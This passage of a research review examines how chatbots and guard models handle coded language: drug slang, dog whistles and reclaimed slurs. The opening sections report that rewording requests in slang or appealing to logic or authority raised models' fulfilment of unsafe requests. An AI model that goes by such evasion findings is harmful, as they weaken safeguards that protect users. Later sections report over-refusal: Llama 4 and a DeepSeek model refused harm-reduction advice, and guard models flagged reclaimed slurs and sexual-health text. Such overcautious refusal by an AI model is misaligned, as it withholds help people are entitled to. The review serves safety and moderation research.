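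In the Claude models, by contrast, appeals to logic were the most effective alteration and raised fulfilment above 57%. Latif and colleagues give separate scores for slang only where it was a model's worst style. For the Claude models, they give an average over six writing styles, including slang and misspellings. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 19.9%, compared with 18.2% for the original wording, and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 23.6%, compared with 23.2%. These small changes don't rule out a larger effect from slang, since GPT-5.5 averaged only 19.3% over the same six styles but reached 26.1% with slang alone.

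Slang also remained a weak point after extra safety training. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, using only 30 different prompts. Its fulfilment rate for requests in their original wording fell from 38.5% to 19.0%. The style with the highest fulfilment rate was an appeal to authority before training, at 58.8%, and slang afterwards, at 23.4%. By these figures, slang ended only 4.4 points above the original wording, but the study separately reports a rise of 5.7 points. Latif and colleagues acknowledge this discrepancy but don't resolve it.

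The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged GPT-5.5's replies to the original requests, it found 3.4% unsafe, while SORRY-Bench's own judge counted 17.0% as fulfilled. SORRY-Bench includes topics such as legal advice, where a helpful reply may do no harm, so some of the extra replies GPT-5.5 gave to slang requests may also have been harmless.

### Drug slang

No published experiment seems to have sent models the same drug requests in standard words and in slang and compared the refusals. DogBench covers hateful language, and the slang scores from SORRY-Bench combine 44 topics. Carpenter and colleagues tested whether models recognize opioid slang, but didn't ask the models for help with drugs.

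Their study includes one incidental result about a safeguard. When they sent GPT-4 the 5,895 tweets containing "smack", the service returned a content restriction error for 267 of them. Of those 267, 262 had nothing to do with opioids and five were unclear, so the filter blocked none of the 28 tweets that were about opioids. It was probably reacting to the violent sense of "smack". At that rate, we would expect it to block only one or two of the 28 by chance, so blocking none of them doesn't prove that it ignored the drug sense, but the blocks didn't help separate opioid tweets from the rest.

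The closest controlled evidence concerns formal chemical identifiers rather than coded terms. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) compared how often models refused requests that identified the same compounds in different standard ways. Averaged across models, switching identifiers changed the refusal rate by about 15 percentage points for compounds restricted under anti-doping rules and about 8 points for chemical warfare agents.

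The refusal rates don't show why the name mattered. A model may fail to link an identifier to its compound, or it may make the link and still be less likely to refuse. Drug slang raises the same question, with the added difficulty that many slang terms, unlike chemical identifiers, also have an innocent meaning.

### Separating the two failures

To tell whether a model misread a coded term or understood it and failed to refuse, researchers need at least three prompts for each request, each in its own chat:

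- the request with the explicit term
- the same request with only that term replaced by the coded one
- a question asking what the coded term means in that sentence

Researchers should ask the model what the coded term means in a separate chat, so that the question doesn't alert it before it answers the request. The question should also avoid hints such as the word "secretly", which helped GPT-3 interpret dog whistles. Models can give different replies to the same prompt, so they should send each prompt several times. If a model refuses to explain the term, researchers should record that separately, because the refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the meaning.

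The judge should know the intended meaning and sort replies into refusals, replies that help with the hidden request, and replies that answer an innocent question. SORRY-Bench groups the third kind with refusals, while DogBench sometimes groups it with harmful replies. Both practices hide how often models answer the innocent question.

The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. Suppose that researchers test 100 requests, and the model answers five of the explicit versions. The coded versions give these results, where "answered" means any reply that isn't a refusal:

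| Coded term | Requests | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized | 70 | 14 | 56 |
| Not recognized | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 38 | 62 |

The coded wording leads to 33 extra answers (38 − 5), some of which come from misreading. The model answers 20% of the requests whose terms it recognizes (14 of 70). If someone explained the 30 unfamiliar terms and the model treated them the same way, it would answer 6 of those 30 requests instead of 24. By this estimate, misreading accounts for 18 of the extra answers.

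The model would then still answer 20 of the 100 coded requests, compared with 5 of the explicit ones. The other 15 extra answers come from the model recognizing what a coded term means but not acting on it.

The general formula is:

extra answers = (1 − p)(n − r) + (r − e)

Here p is the share of coded terms that the model recognizes, r is its answer rate when it recognizes the term, n is its answer rate when it doesn't, and e is its answer rate for the explicit versions. The first part is the effect of misreading the term, and the second is the effect of recognizing it but not acting on that. With the invented numbers, the formula gives 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.20) + (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.18 + 0.15.

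Misreading may not explain all 24 answers to requests with unrecognized terms. The model also answered some of the explicit versions, so it might have answered some of these requests even if it had known the terms.

The calculation assumes that the model would treat explained terms like recognized ones. This may be wrong, for example if unfamiliar terms are more common in subjects where the model refuses less readily whatever the wording. Researchers can check by resending each coded request with a short explanation of the term. If the model then answered 12 of the 30 requests instead of 6, misreading would account for only 12 of the extra answers, and not acting for 21.

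Researchers should also compare the model's responses to the explicit versions between the recognized and unrecognized groups. For example, if most of the five explicit requests it answered were in the unrecognized group, that would be a sign that the model is more permissive about those subjects.

### When a misread answer does harm

When a model misreads a request, its answer is often useless to someone seeking instructions. For example, it might send a user who asked about "pot" to a kitchen shop. If all 24 answers to unrecognized terms in the invented example were useless in this way, the coded requests would produce 14 harmful replies instead of 38, while the explicit versions would still produce at most five.

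Teaching this model the 30 missing terms would lower the total number of answers but could raise the number of harmful ones. If it still answered 20% of the requests it understood, it would give harmful replies to 6 of the 30 requests it had previously misread. A developer who tracked only refusals would see an improvement, because the total number of answers would fall from 38 to 20, but all 20 would be harmful.

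The harm of a hateful message depends on how other people read it. Suppose a user asks for a slogan against "cosmopolitan elites", and the model takes this to mean rich people in big cities. If the user publishes the slogan, antisemitic readers will still recognize the phrase as a reference to Jews. It therefore makes sense for DogBench to score such text by its hidden meaning, even though the score is weak evidence of what the model understood.

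The same applies when a model translates or improves a user's own text. If it corrects the grammar in an advertisement for "pot", buyers can still decode the word. Some practical advice is also useful even if the model doesn't decode the term. Instructions for packing a parcel securely work equally well for a saucepan and for drugs.

The consequences of a misreading therefore depend on the task. The model usually has to understand the coded term to provide harmful information about the hidden subject, but it can do harm without understanding the term when the user needs text for other people to read or advice that would apply to almost anything.

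## Methods for finding and decoding coded terms

A developer can explain a coded term to a model only after somebody has noticed the term and worked out what it means. Researchers have built programs to help with this, mainly for people who moderate forums and social media. The work divides into three tasks:

- *Discovery* means finding coded terms that nobody has listed yet. A program takes a large collection of posts and some known terms, and produces a list of candidates.
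- *Disambiguation* means deciding whether a word has its coded meaning in a particular sentence. "Speed" is a drug in some posts and a rate of travel in others.
- *Naming* means stating what a coded term stands for, for example that "pot" stands for marijuana.

Papers use "detection" for both discovery and disambiguation, so two detection scores may measure different things.

### Finding candidates by filling gaps

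Zhu and colleagues (2021) assumed that a word that can fill the same gaps in sentences as drug names probably refers to a drug too. Their method needs a list of formal drug names and a large collection of posts, but no examples labelled by people. It is *self-supervised*, meaning it creates its own training examples by hiding the listed names in the posts.

The program relies on BERT, an older language model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. It works in five steps:

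1. Train BERT further on the posts, so that it learns how people write there.
2. Collect the sentences that contain a formal drug name, and hide the name.
3. Have BERT rank the words that could fill each gap. Keep the sentence only if a formal drug name is among the top five.
4. For every word in BERT's vocabulary, add up its probabilities across the sentences that remain.
5. Rank the words by their totals.

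The total for a word c is:

w(c) = Σ h(c, m)

Here h(c, m) is the probability that BERT gives to word c in sentence m, and the sum covers every sentence that passed step 3.

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a post reads "He went to a clinic for his heroin addiction." The program hides "heroin", and BERT suggests heroin (0.30), alcohol (0.18), cocaine (0.12), gambling (0.10) and pot (0.06). The program keeps the sentence because the top five include two formal drug names, and "pot" now has a total of 0.06. For "The smell of marijuana smoke filled the hall", BERT might suggest cigarette (0.40), tobacco (0.16), marijuana (0.15), pot (0.14) and wood (0.05). The program keeps this sentence too, which raises the total for "pot" to 0.20, just above alcohol at 0.18.

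The third step removes sentences that could be about almost anything. For example, the writer of one post asked why a certain drug was so hard to find, but "jobs", "gold" or "him" would fit just as well in place of the drug's name. Keeping that sentence would move "gold" up the ranking for no good reason.

"Cigarette" has the highest total in the invented example, and the real program made similar mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues ran it on about 1.27 million posts from 46 Reddit forums, most of them about drugs or dark-web markets, "alcohol" and "cigarettes" ranked high. They checked the candidates against a list of drug slang from the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Half of the top ten and 36% of the top 100 were on the list. When the researchers skipped the third step, the share of the top ten was 30%.

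The DEA list was incomplete, so these figures are somewhat too low. The researchers looked at ten of the supposed mistakes and judged that five were real drug terms, including "mushrooms" and "cannabis". The program finds words that people use in the same way as drug names, including ordinary names such as "cannabis", so a person still has to pick out the coded ones.

The researchers didn't measure how many coded terms the program missed. Some terms on the DEA list never appeared in the posts, and others may have appeared only in their innocent sense, so there was no fair count of the terms the program should have found.

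### Naming what a term stands for

To work out which drug a candidate term such as "pot" refers to, the program collects every sentence that contains the term and hides it. A first classifier discards sentences that don't seem to be about drugs, such as one about a pot of soup. A second classifier then chooses one of 33 formal drug names for each remaining sentence, and the program selects the name chosen most often. In an example with "weed", the program selects marijuana, which the classifier chose for 36,100 sentences, compared with 4,200 for ecstasy.

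Training the classifiers requires no labelling either. When the program hides "heroin" in a sentence, it already knows that "heroin" is the right answer.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on weapons and sex. The table shows the share of candidates that were on the reference lists and how often the program named a correctly discovered term.

| Subject | Correct in top 10 | Correct in top 100 | Named at first guess | Named within three guesses | First guess by chance |
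|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 50% | 36% | 20% | 38% | 3% |
| Weapons | 40% | 20% | 33% | 67% | 11% |
| Sex | 70% | 19% | 32% | 64% | 8% |

The program's first guess at a term's meaning was usually wrong, though much more accurate than chance. For drugs, the second classifier chose the right name in 24% of single test sentences. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the other 32 names, the right name would nearly always be the most frequent choice across thousands of sentences. The program got only 20% of the terms right, so the mistakes must be concentrated on particular drugs. These may be the drugs with the most training sentences, since some names had a few hundred and others about 100,000.

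The first classifier was right about 90% of the time, but its task was easier than separating two meanings of "pot". The test mixed sentences about drugs with random sentences in which the program had hidden a random word.

In a preliminary trial on hate speech, the method produced many false matches. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because drug terms have specific meanings, whereas people in their data used racial slurs loosely and interchangeably with ordinary swearwords.

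### Judging the context without the word

A list of discovered terms isn't enough to determine whether "speed" means a drug in a particular post. Song and colleagues' 2025 detector, JEDIS, addresses this by estimating the probability that a given word in a sentence refers to a drug. Their definition of "drug jargon" includes formal names as well as slang.

The researchers began with 46 unambiguous drug names. They created positive examples by hiding these names in sentences, and negative examples by hiding other nouns, both in the same sentences and in sentences without any of the 46 names. Because the classifier's input excludes the hidden word, it can't memorize the list and has to learn what people write around drug names. This should also help it recognize new terms and odd spellings.

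Context isn't always enough. In "Oh boy do I love ketamine", the hidden word could just as easily be "Fridays". JEDIS therefore has a second part that does see the word, and combines the two estimates:

p = α × p(context) + (1 − α) × p(word)

Song and colleagues restricted α to between 0.9 and 0.99, because lower values made the detector rely too much on the 46 names. Suppose α is 0.9 and the context gives a probability of 0.5. If the word part gives "ketamine" 0.9 and "Fridays" 0.1, the combined results are 0.54 and 0.46, so with a cut-off of 0.5 only "ketamine" counts as a drug. But if the context gives 0.6, the result is at least 0.54, so any word would count as a drug. This helps explain why JEDIS often flagged alcohol and caffeine, which people discuss in much the same way as illegal drugs.

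The researchers trained one version of JEDIS on the Reddit posts that Zhu and colleagues used and another on about 1.23 million posts from the forum of Silk Road, a dark-web drug market that the FBI closed in 2013. For the test, two specialists from a cybersecurity company marked the drug terms in 1,000 sentences from each source. The table gives the main results. *Precision* is the share of flagged words that referred to drugs, and *recall* is the share of drug words that the method flagged.

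| Method | Reddit precision | Reddit recall | Reddit F1 | Silk Road F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEDIS | 67% | 62% | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| BERT filling the gap in each sentence | 52% | 61% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini with detailed instructions | 43% | 79% | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| List from Word2Vec | 89% | 24% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| List from the method of Zhu and colleagues | 59% | 26% | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The Reddit test had 447 drug words among 4,559 nouns. At these rates, JEDIS found about 277 of them and raised about 139 false alarms, while GPT-4o-mini found about 354 but raised about 468 false alarms. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when the study appeared, and the opioid tests by Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a current flagship model might do much better.

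The two lists did badly partly because the researchers excluded every sentence containing one of the 46 formal names, which a list would have caught easily. The test is therefore a good measure of how well each method handles terms outside the starting list, but it understates how much a list would catch on a real forum.

The older method also can suggest only words in BERT's vocabulary, and BERT builds other words from fragments. "Valium" isn't in the vocabulary, so the method could never suggest it. BERT splits "meth" into "met" and "h", so the method suggested "met".

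JEDIS should also avoid flagging innocent uses, because it checks the context each time. Song and colleagues don't give a separate score for words with both drug-related and innocent uses, such as "speed", so we can't tell how well it does this. Word2Vec, which stores one meaning per word, had the highest precision in the table because it listed mostly words that nearly always refer to drugs, and it missed "speed" and "weed".

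Zhu and colleagues improved their list by discarding vague sentences, but Song and colleagues got worse results when they trained JEDIS only on clear ones. Its recall on Reddit was 28%, compared with 62% for a version trained on the same number of unfiltered sentences. The apparent contradiction comes from the difference in tasks. A program that searches a million posts for candidates can skip vague sentences because plenty of others remain, but a detector has to classify every sentence it receives, so it needs vague ones in its training data.

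JEDIS's performance also depends on its starting list and the source of its training posts. With only 23 of the 46 starting names, recall on Reddit dropped to 34%. A version trained on Silk Road and tested on Reddit had an F1 score of 0.59 instead of 0.64, and the reverse test gave 0.56 instead of 0.63.

### Separating coded and innocent uses of dog whistles

Dog whistles are harder to disambiguate because their coded and innocent meanings can appear in similar political sentences. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, first asked models to find and define dog whistles on their own. On 100 sentences, the best model, an early version of Gemini with examples in its prompt, was 87% accurate at judging whether a dog whistle was present, 76% at identifying the term and 74% at defining it.

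The researchers then made the task easier by telling the model the dog whistle and its coded meaning. Each prompt also included about ten sentences containing the term, and the model had to label each one as coded or innocent and explain why. The researchers asked the same question several times and kept a label only if it was the same every time. In a test with 124 sentences and 13 dog whistles, about 96% of the sentences that GPT-4 consistently labelled as coded really were. Recall was lower because the method discards every sentence that the model labels inconsistently.

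To build the Silent Signals dataset, Kruk and colleagues searched Reddit comments and US congressional speeches for terms from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary. They found about 7.1 million matches, applied the method to a random sample of more than 100,000, and kept 16,550 examples, about four fifths of them from Reddit. They checked 400 of these by hand and found a precision of 85.3%, below the 96% in the test.

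A drop like this is likely when coded uses are rarer in the real data than in the test. Suppose a model accepts 80% of coded uses and 3% of innocent ones. If half of the sentences are coded, about 96% of those it accepts really are coded. If only 18% are coded, the figure for the same model falls to about 85%. The 80%, 3% and 18% are invented, but they fit the published results fairly well.

Some of the apparent errors were coded uses with a different hidden meaning. The glossary lists "terrorist" as an anti-Muslim dog whistle, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals. Counting such cases as correct raises precision to 89.4%. Recognizing a word's coded meaning doesn't reveal whether the speaker endorses it, and in most of the remaining errors the speaker referred to that meaning without endorsing it. In one, a member of Congress reported fears in the Muslim world that the campaign against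 terrorism would become a war against Islam.

The dataset has few examples of the terms that are hardest to disambiguate. The researchers left "federal reserve", "based", "single" and "XX" out of the Congress data because in a first look they had found many innocent uses and no coded ones. They also took fewer Reddit posts with "based" and "single". This kept costs down, but the 85.3% precision might have been lower if they had included these terms at their natural frequency.

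Safety training also sometimes interfered. Gemini's service blocked some replies about sentences with words such as "terrorists", even after the researchers had turned off the adjustable safety settings. Mixtral did the task only when the prompt described it as content moderation.

In a smaller test, Kruk and colleagues checked whether seeing a dog whistle in use helps a model define it. GPT-4 gave a fully correct definition for 69.2% of the terms, with or without three to seven examples of coded use. If partly correct answers count, the examples raised its score from 84.6% to 92.3%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 13 terms, so the improvement amounts to one term. For well-documented dog whistles, GPT-4 probably relied on what it had learned in training. The result is weak evidence about new terms, for which a model would have to depend on the examples.

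### Searching for dog whistles that nobody has listed

*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) presents FETCH!, a benchmark that tests how well programs discover dog whistles. Each program gets a collection of posts and about a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in them, and has to find the rest.

They used three collections, each with rarer coded terms than the last. The easiest was the Silent Signals dataset, where every text should contain a dog whistle. The next was about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The hardest was 7 million tweets, of which one million contained a string that matched a known dog whistle.

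The researchers also built a program called EarShot. It converts every post into an embedding and, for each post that contains a known dog whistle, finds the nearest neighbour, which may express a similar idea in other words. In the direct version, a language model lists any dog whistles it finds in these neighbours. In the keyword version, a classifier or language model first discards posts that seem harmless, and a simpler program then picks out the important words from the rest.

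The table gives each method's best F0.5 score out of 100. This score combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision, because a person has to check every suggestion.

| Collection | Word2Vec | Gap-filling method of Zhu and colleagues | EarShot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent Signals | 5.9 | 1.1 | 23.3 |
| Gab | 1.9 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Twitter | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

EarShot was clearly better than the other methods, but its scores on Gab and Twitter were too low for practical use. The published percentages for Twitter are consistent with a total of 136 hidden dog whistles. The keyword version made about 20 suggestions and found two of them. The direct version found 82, but a moderator would have had to read roughly 8,700 suggestions to pick them out.

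The gap-filling method did far worse here than it had on drugs. Many dog whistles are phrases, such as "family values", but BERT-style models fill a gap with a single word from a fixed vocabulary. The method also did poorly in the earlier trial on hate speech.

The benchmark is rough. Sasse and colleagues identified dog whistles on Gab and Twitter by matching strings, so a term counted as present even if everyone in the collection used it innocently. A program would lose points for correctly ignoring such a term, or for finding a real dog whistle that was missing from the reference list.

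A bigger problem is that the hidden terms came from the public glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues, which the language models may have seen in training. A term's age seems to matter, since EarShot tended to find older, better-known terms and had trouble with those that appeared around 2020 or later, although it found a few. No method found dog whistles that consist of emoji, such as the OK sign. They also missed "Federal Reserve", whose coded use depends heavily on context.

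On Gab, the keyword version of EarShot mostly returned open slurs, while the much simpler Word2Vec found several subtler terms. The likely cause is the hate speech classifier that EarShot used to discard harmless posts. It kept openly hateful posts but removed those with hidden hatred, which EarShot was supposed to search.

### How the methods compare

No study has run all four methods on the same data, and their scores come from different tasks. The table therefore compares what each method can do.

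| Method | New terms | Terms with a common innocent meaning | Very short texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling (Zhu and colleagues) | Finds single words that are in BERT's vocabulary | Can find them, but the list alone doesn't separate coded from innocent uses | Discards those that could be about anything |
| JEDIS (Song and colleagues) | Can flag an unfamiliar word the first time it appears | Judges each use, but has no separate score for these terms | Training left out sentences of fewer than six words |
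| Silent Signals (Kruk and colleagues) | Needs the term and its meaning in advance | Designed for them, but left out some of the hardest | Not tested separately |
| EarShot (Sasse and colleagues) | Can find phrases, but favours older terms | Missed several that depend on context | Not tested separately |

The best evidence on unfamiliar terms comes from JEDIS. None of the 178 different drug terms in its Reddit test was on its starting list, and it found 101 of them. However, BERT had already been trained on text from the same forum, so the terms weren't entirely new to the system. The cross-forum tests, with F1 scores of 0.56 and 0.59, are probably a better guide to how it would handle new vocabulary.

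When a known term also has an innocent meaning, the approach in Silent Signals has an advantage over JEDIS. It gives the model the coded meaning, so the model only has to determine whether that meaning fits. JEDIS relies on the context and general patterns in how people discuss drugs.

Evidence on short texts is almost entirely missing. Song and colleagues gave JEDIS up to three extra sentences on each side. Precision rose but recall and F1 fell, which they attribute to errors in the automatic labels. Extra context doesn't necessarily help a detector trained on single sentences, although it helped the larger language model that Okatsu and colleagues tested on Discord messages.

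### Applying the methods to a single chat request

A chat request may be one short sentence with no earlier conversation. If we hide the last word of "Where can a fourteen-year-old buy pot?", the gap could hold "beer", "fireworks" or "shoes". The context doesn't show that the word is a drug, so a detector that gives at least 90% of the weight to context would have little evidence. A short context can sometimes rule out a coded meaning even when it couldn't have proved one. In "Where can a fourteen-year-old buy a pot for her lilies?", the last few words make the drug meaning very unlikely.

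A developer can search forum posts for coded terms before any chat begins, have people check the candidates, and store the confirmed terms with their meanings. When a request contains one of these terms, a model can compare the stored meaning with the sentence, as GPT-4 did for Silent Signals. Those prompts also included nine other sentences, which a chat request would lack, but the developer could store a few labelled examples to use instead. None of the four studies tested this arrangement.

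The low scores for naming may be less of a problem in a chat than they seem. To apply a rule against helping children to buy drugs, a safeguard only has to classify "pot" as a drug. The exact name matters more when someone asks whether two substances are dangerous together, because a wrong guess could lead to wrong medical advice.

Other parts of the methods transfer less easily to chatbots. Kruk and colleagues could discard every sentence for which GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers, because they only needed reliable examples. A chatbot has to reply to every request, including those whose meaning its decoder can't determine.

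False alarms may outnumber correct flags in ordinary use, as with the Chinese reviews that Wan and colleagues studied. If only 1% of 10,000 requests containing a listed term used it in its coded sense, the hypothetical model from the Silent Signals example would flag 80 coded requests and 297 innocent ones, so only about 21% of its flags would be correct. Published precision figures from drug forums or hand-built tests are therefore probably too high for ordinary chats.

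A stored list also lags behind new vocabulary, because discovery programs can find a term only after people have used it in posts, and someone then has to confirm what it means.

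## When ordinary speakers are mistaken for harmful ones

A safeguard can decode a term correctly and still misclassify the person who used it. "Pot" means cannabis in a dealer's advertisement, a worried parent's question, and a patient's question about mixing the drug with a prescription. Sex educators on TikTok use algospeak because they expect the platform to remove harmless videos by mistake, so their spelling shows only that they expect moderation. The student cyber defenders whose requests models refused also used the same vocabulary as attackers. A coded term is therefore better evidence of a subject or a community than of the speaker's intention.

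### The same words from different speakers

People sometimes *reclaim* a slur against their own group, using it among themselves with pride or affection, though it remains an insult when outsiders use it. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) measured how much the speaker's identity matters. They turned tweets by non-binary authors into 109 templates, filled the gaps with different slurs, and had six transgender and non-binary annotators judge the sentences. The annotators judged them harmful in 15.5% of cases if the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and in 82.4% if not.

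The instructions created part of this gap, because most of the study's criteria for harm applied only to outsiders. The researchers had also picked tweets that seemed non-derogatory, so neither percentage describes slurs online in general. But the annotators' judgements often depended on who had written the tweet, which the text didn't show. A chatbot has the same problem, since it usually doesn't know who is writing and can't check what users claim about themselves.

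Telling the models that the author belonged to the group didn't help much. With that information in the prompt, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral all had F1 scores below 0.4 at identifying harmful posts. Four worked examples with explanations raised the best score to 0.53.

The models did even worse on 464 sentences whose wording made clear that the author belonged to the group, as when the writer says "us". The published percentages are consistent with 15 of these sentences being harmful. If that is right, GPT-3.5 without the extra help flagged 14 of the 15 but also roughly 270 of the 449 harmless ones, so only about 5% of its flags were correct. Flagging 60% of harmless sentences is a serious failure regardless of how many harmful ones are in the set, but the 5% figure is low partly because there were so few.

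### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a much better filter will be wrong most of the time if harmful uses are rare. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 10,000 messages use a term in its coded sense and one in 100 of them is harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Messages | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 | 10 |
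| Harmless | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, or about 15%. The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of messages that are harmful, c is the share of harmful messages the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless messages it flags.

Catching every harmful message would raise the share of flagged messages that are harmful only from 15% to 17%. Cutting false flags from 5% to 1% of harmless messages would raise it to 48%.

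### Reclaimed slurs

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews evidence that moderation systems judge harm by vocabulary instead of by what a message does. One of its main examples is HateCheck, a public set of test sentences from 2021 that includes the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights" and the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you."

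HateCheck tested two research classifiers and two commercial moderation services. The four wrongly labelled 60% to 82% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs as hateful, and the commercial services did worst. All four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, which suggests that rude words alone didn't cause the errors. Sabadin and colleagues think the systems had seen plenty of friendly swearing in training but few slurs used in solidarity.

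Those systems are now old, but some newer ones still make the same mistake. Sabadin and colleagues ran HateCheck on the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, a guard model that Alibaba released in 2025. The model flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have a commercial interest in arguing against judging by vocabulary. They used public test sentences and openly available models, so others can check the figures.

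HateCheck's sentences are short and written for testing. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. It compared these labels with the verdicts of four moderation systems and four general-purpose models, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything worse. For the three slurs combined, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur reclaimed in Black communities, nearly every system scored below zero.

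The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. A guard model that received only the post lacked this information, and an outsider could have written the post. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the missing information rather than from misreading.

WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur and nearly every derogatory one. Its verdicts on these posts therefore gave almost no information beyond the presence of a slur. However, its developers built it to check conversations with chatbots, so social media posts were an unfamiliar kind of input.

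Chance and Chang also tried adding a statement that reclaimed language is allowed to the policy that Google's ShieldGemma reads with each text. The model's average estimated probability that a post broke the policy fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 score for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to the model becoming more lenient overall. The larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that ShieldGemma may also have become slightly better at telling them from derogatory ones, but the change still made it more likely to miss real insults.

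### Guard models and sexual vocabulary

A similar problem may affect people who write about sex. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares three guard models with four filters that developers use to clean web text before pretraining. One filter rejects any text containing a word from a blocklist of sexual vocabulary. The paper cites earlier work showing that such lists also remove material by sex educators and harmless mentions of body parts.

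Across about 308,000 sentences from the web, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed moderately with the blocklist (Cohen's kappa of 0.498 and 0.504), while Llama Guard 3 agreed only weakly (0.249). Kappa measures how often two systems give the same verdict, allowing for chance, although Stranisci and colleagues describe the guard models as correlated with the blocklist.

The figures don't show that sexual words caused the flags. Pornographic advertisements contain many of those words, but a guard model might flag an advertisement because its meaning breaks a rule against sexual content. Researchers could test whether the words alone matter by comparing matched sentences, such as a medical question and an advertisement that share the same vocabulary.

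The same difficulty affects the audit's results on identity. The table shows the share of sentences each system flagged, separated by whether they mentioned transgender or cisgender (non-transgender) people.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual-vocabulary blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

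Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one filter had flagged, which is why they are so high. The blocklist's rate also rose sharply for sentences about transgender people, so those sentences contained sexual vocabulary more often. The guard models may have reacted to that vocabulary, to the identity terms or to content that was actually sexual.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. This isn't a false-alarm rate for chatbots, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed and asked the students whether to remove the text from training data, not whether a chatbot should respond to it. For example, the students would have kept some advertisements for sex work because removing them might make sex workers less visible.

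### Questions about drugs and suicide

A wrongly flagged social media post loses its audience, but a chatbot that wrongly refuses a health question may leave the user without advice that would prevent an injury. *Harm reduction* is advice that makes drug use less dangerous for people who will use drugs anyway. It has to mention the same drugs and equipment as a request for help getting high.

Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, asked four chatbots 12 questions, mostly about filters that lower the risk of infection when people inject crushed tablets. Addiction specialists helped write the questions, and the researchers scored the answers for completeness against advice from harm-reduction services. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87% and ChatGPT-4o 77%, but a small version of DeepSeek R1 scored 22% and Llama 4 scored 18%. The last two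 refused to explain how to use a filter.

The team ran its tests in July 2025, and newer models may behave differently. *IatroBench* (2026) suggests that the problem persisted. It rates the harm done by what a model leaves out of medical advice on a scale from 0 to 4. Across its nine harm-reduction scenarios, the average was about 0.5 for Mistral, 0.7 for Claude Opus, 1.8 for GPT-5.2 and 2.2 for Llama 4. GPT-5.2 scored the maximum of 4 in one scenario. Several of these scores come from a single reply, so small differences between models mean little.

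Choo and colleagues wrote their questions in clear, standard English and acknowledge that real users may write in slang. No published study appears to have tested chatbots on harm-reduction or self-harm questions in slang, so it is unclear whether slang would make the answers more or less helpful. A model that misreads a drug's nickname may give useless advice, or advice about the wrong drug. But Llama 4 refused a question in plain words, and slang has made some other models less likely to refuse, so a slang version might sometimes get more help. Researchers could test this by rewriting the 12 questions in slang and scoring the answers the same way.

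A safeguard can recognize that someone is talking about their own suicidal thoughts and still respond badly. Under a guard-model policy printed in *Aegis2.0* (2025), text should not "contain confessions or intent of self harm". A guard model that flags "I want to unalive myself" has therefore understood the slang and followed its policy. But if the service then blocks the message and shows an error, a person in distress gets no reply. The same policy allows information about health resources, so the service could instead respond to the flag with a supportive answer and a crisis line.

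### When a low threshold is justified

Many guard models score each text, and the developer chooses a *threshold* above which the system flags it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. For some harms, catching more harmful messages justifies the extra false alarms. If a safeguard misses a request from somebody preparing to abuse a child, the result may be abuse that it could have helped to prevent, whereas a false alarm may only mean that a teacher has to rephrase a question.

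The invented filter makes 495 false alarms to catch 90 harmful messages, so it does more good than harm if a missed case is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm (495 ÷ 90). For child exploitation, most people would put the ratio far higher and accept a filter even if only 15% of its flags were correct.

Blocking every message that contains the term is harder to justify. It would catch the last 10 harmful messages but add 9,405 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if missing a harmful message is at least about 940 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad should therefore support the filter but oppose the ban. The right ratio is a moral judgement that depends on what happens after a message is flagged. Sending the message to a trained reviewer usually harms an innocent user less than closing their account.

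Sabadin and colleagues' tests illustrate the trade-off in real systems. They measured how often guard models flagged harmless English sentences that resembled hate speech, and how often the models missed hateful sentences that contained no slurs or other explicit insults.

| Guard model | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% |
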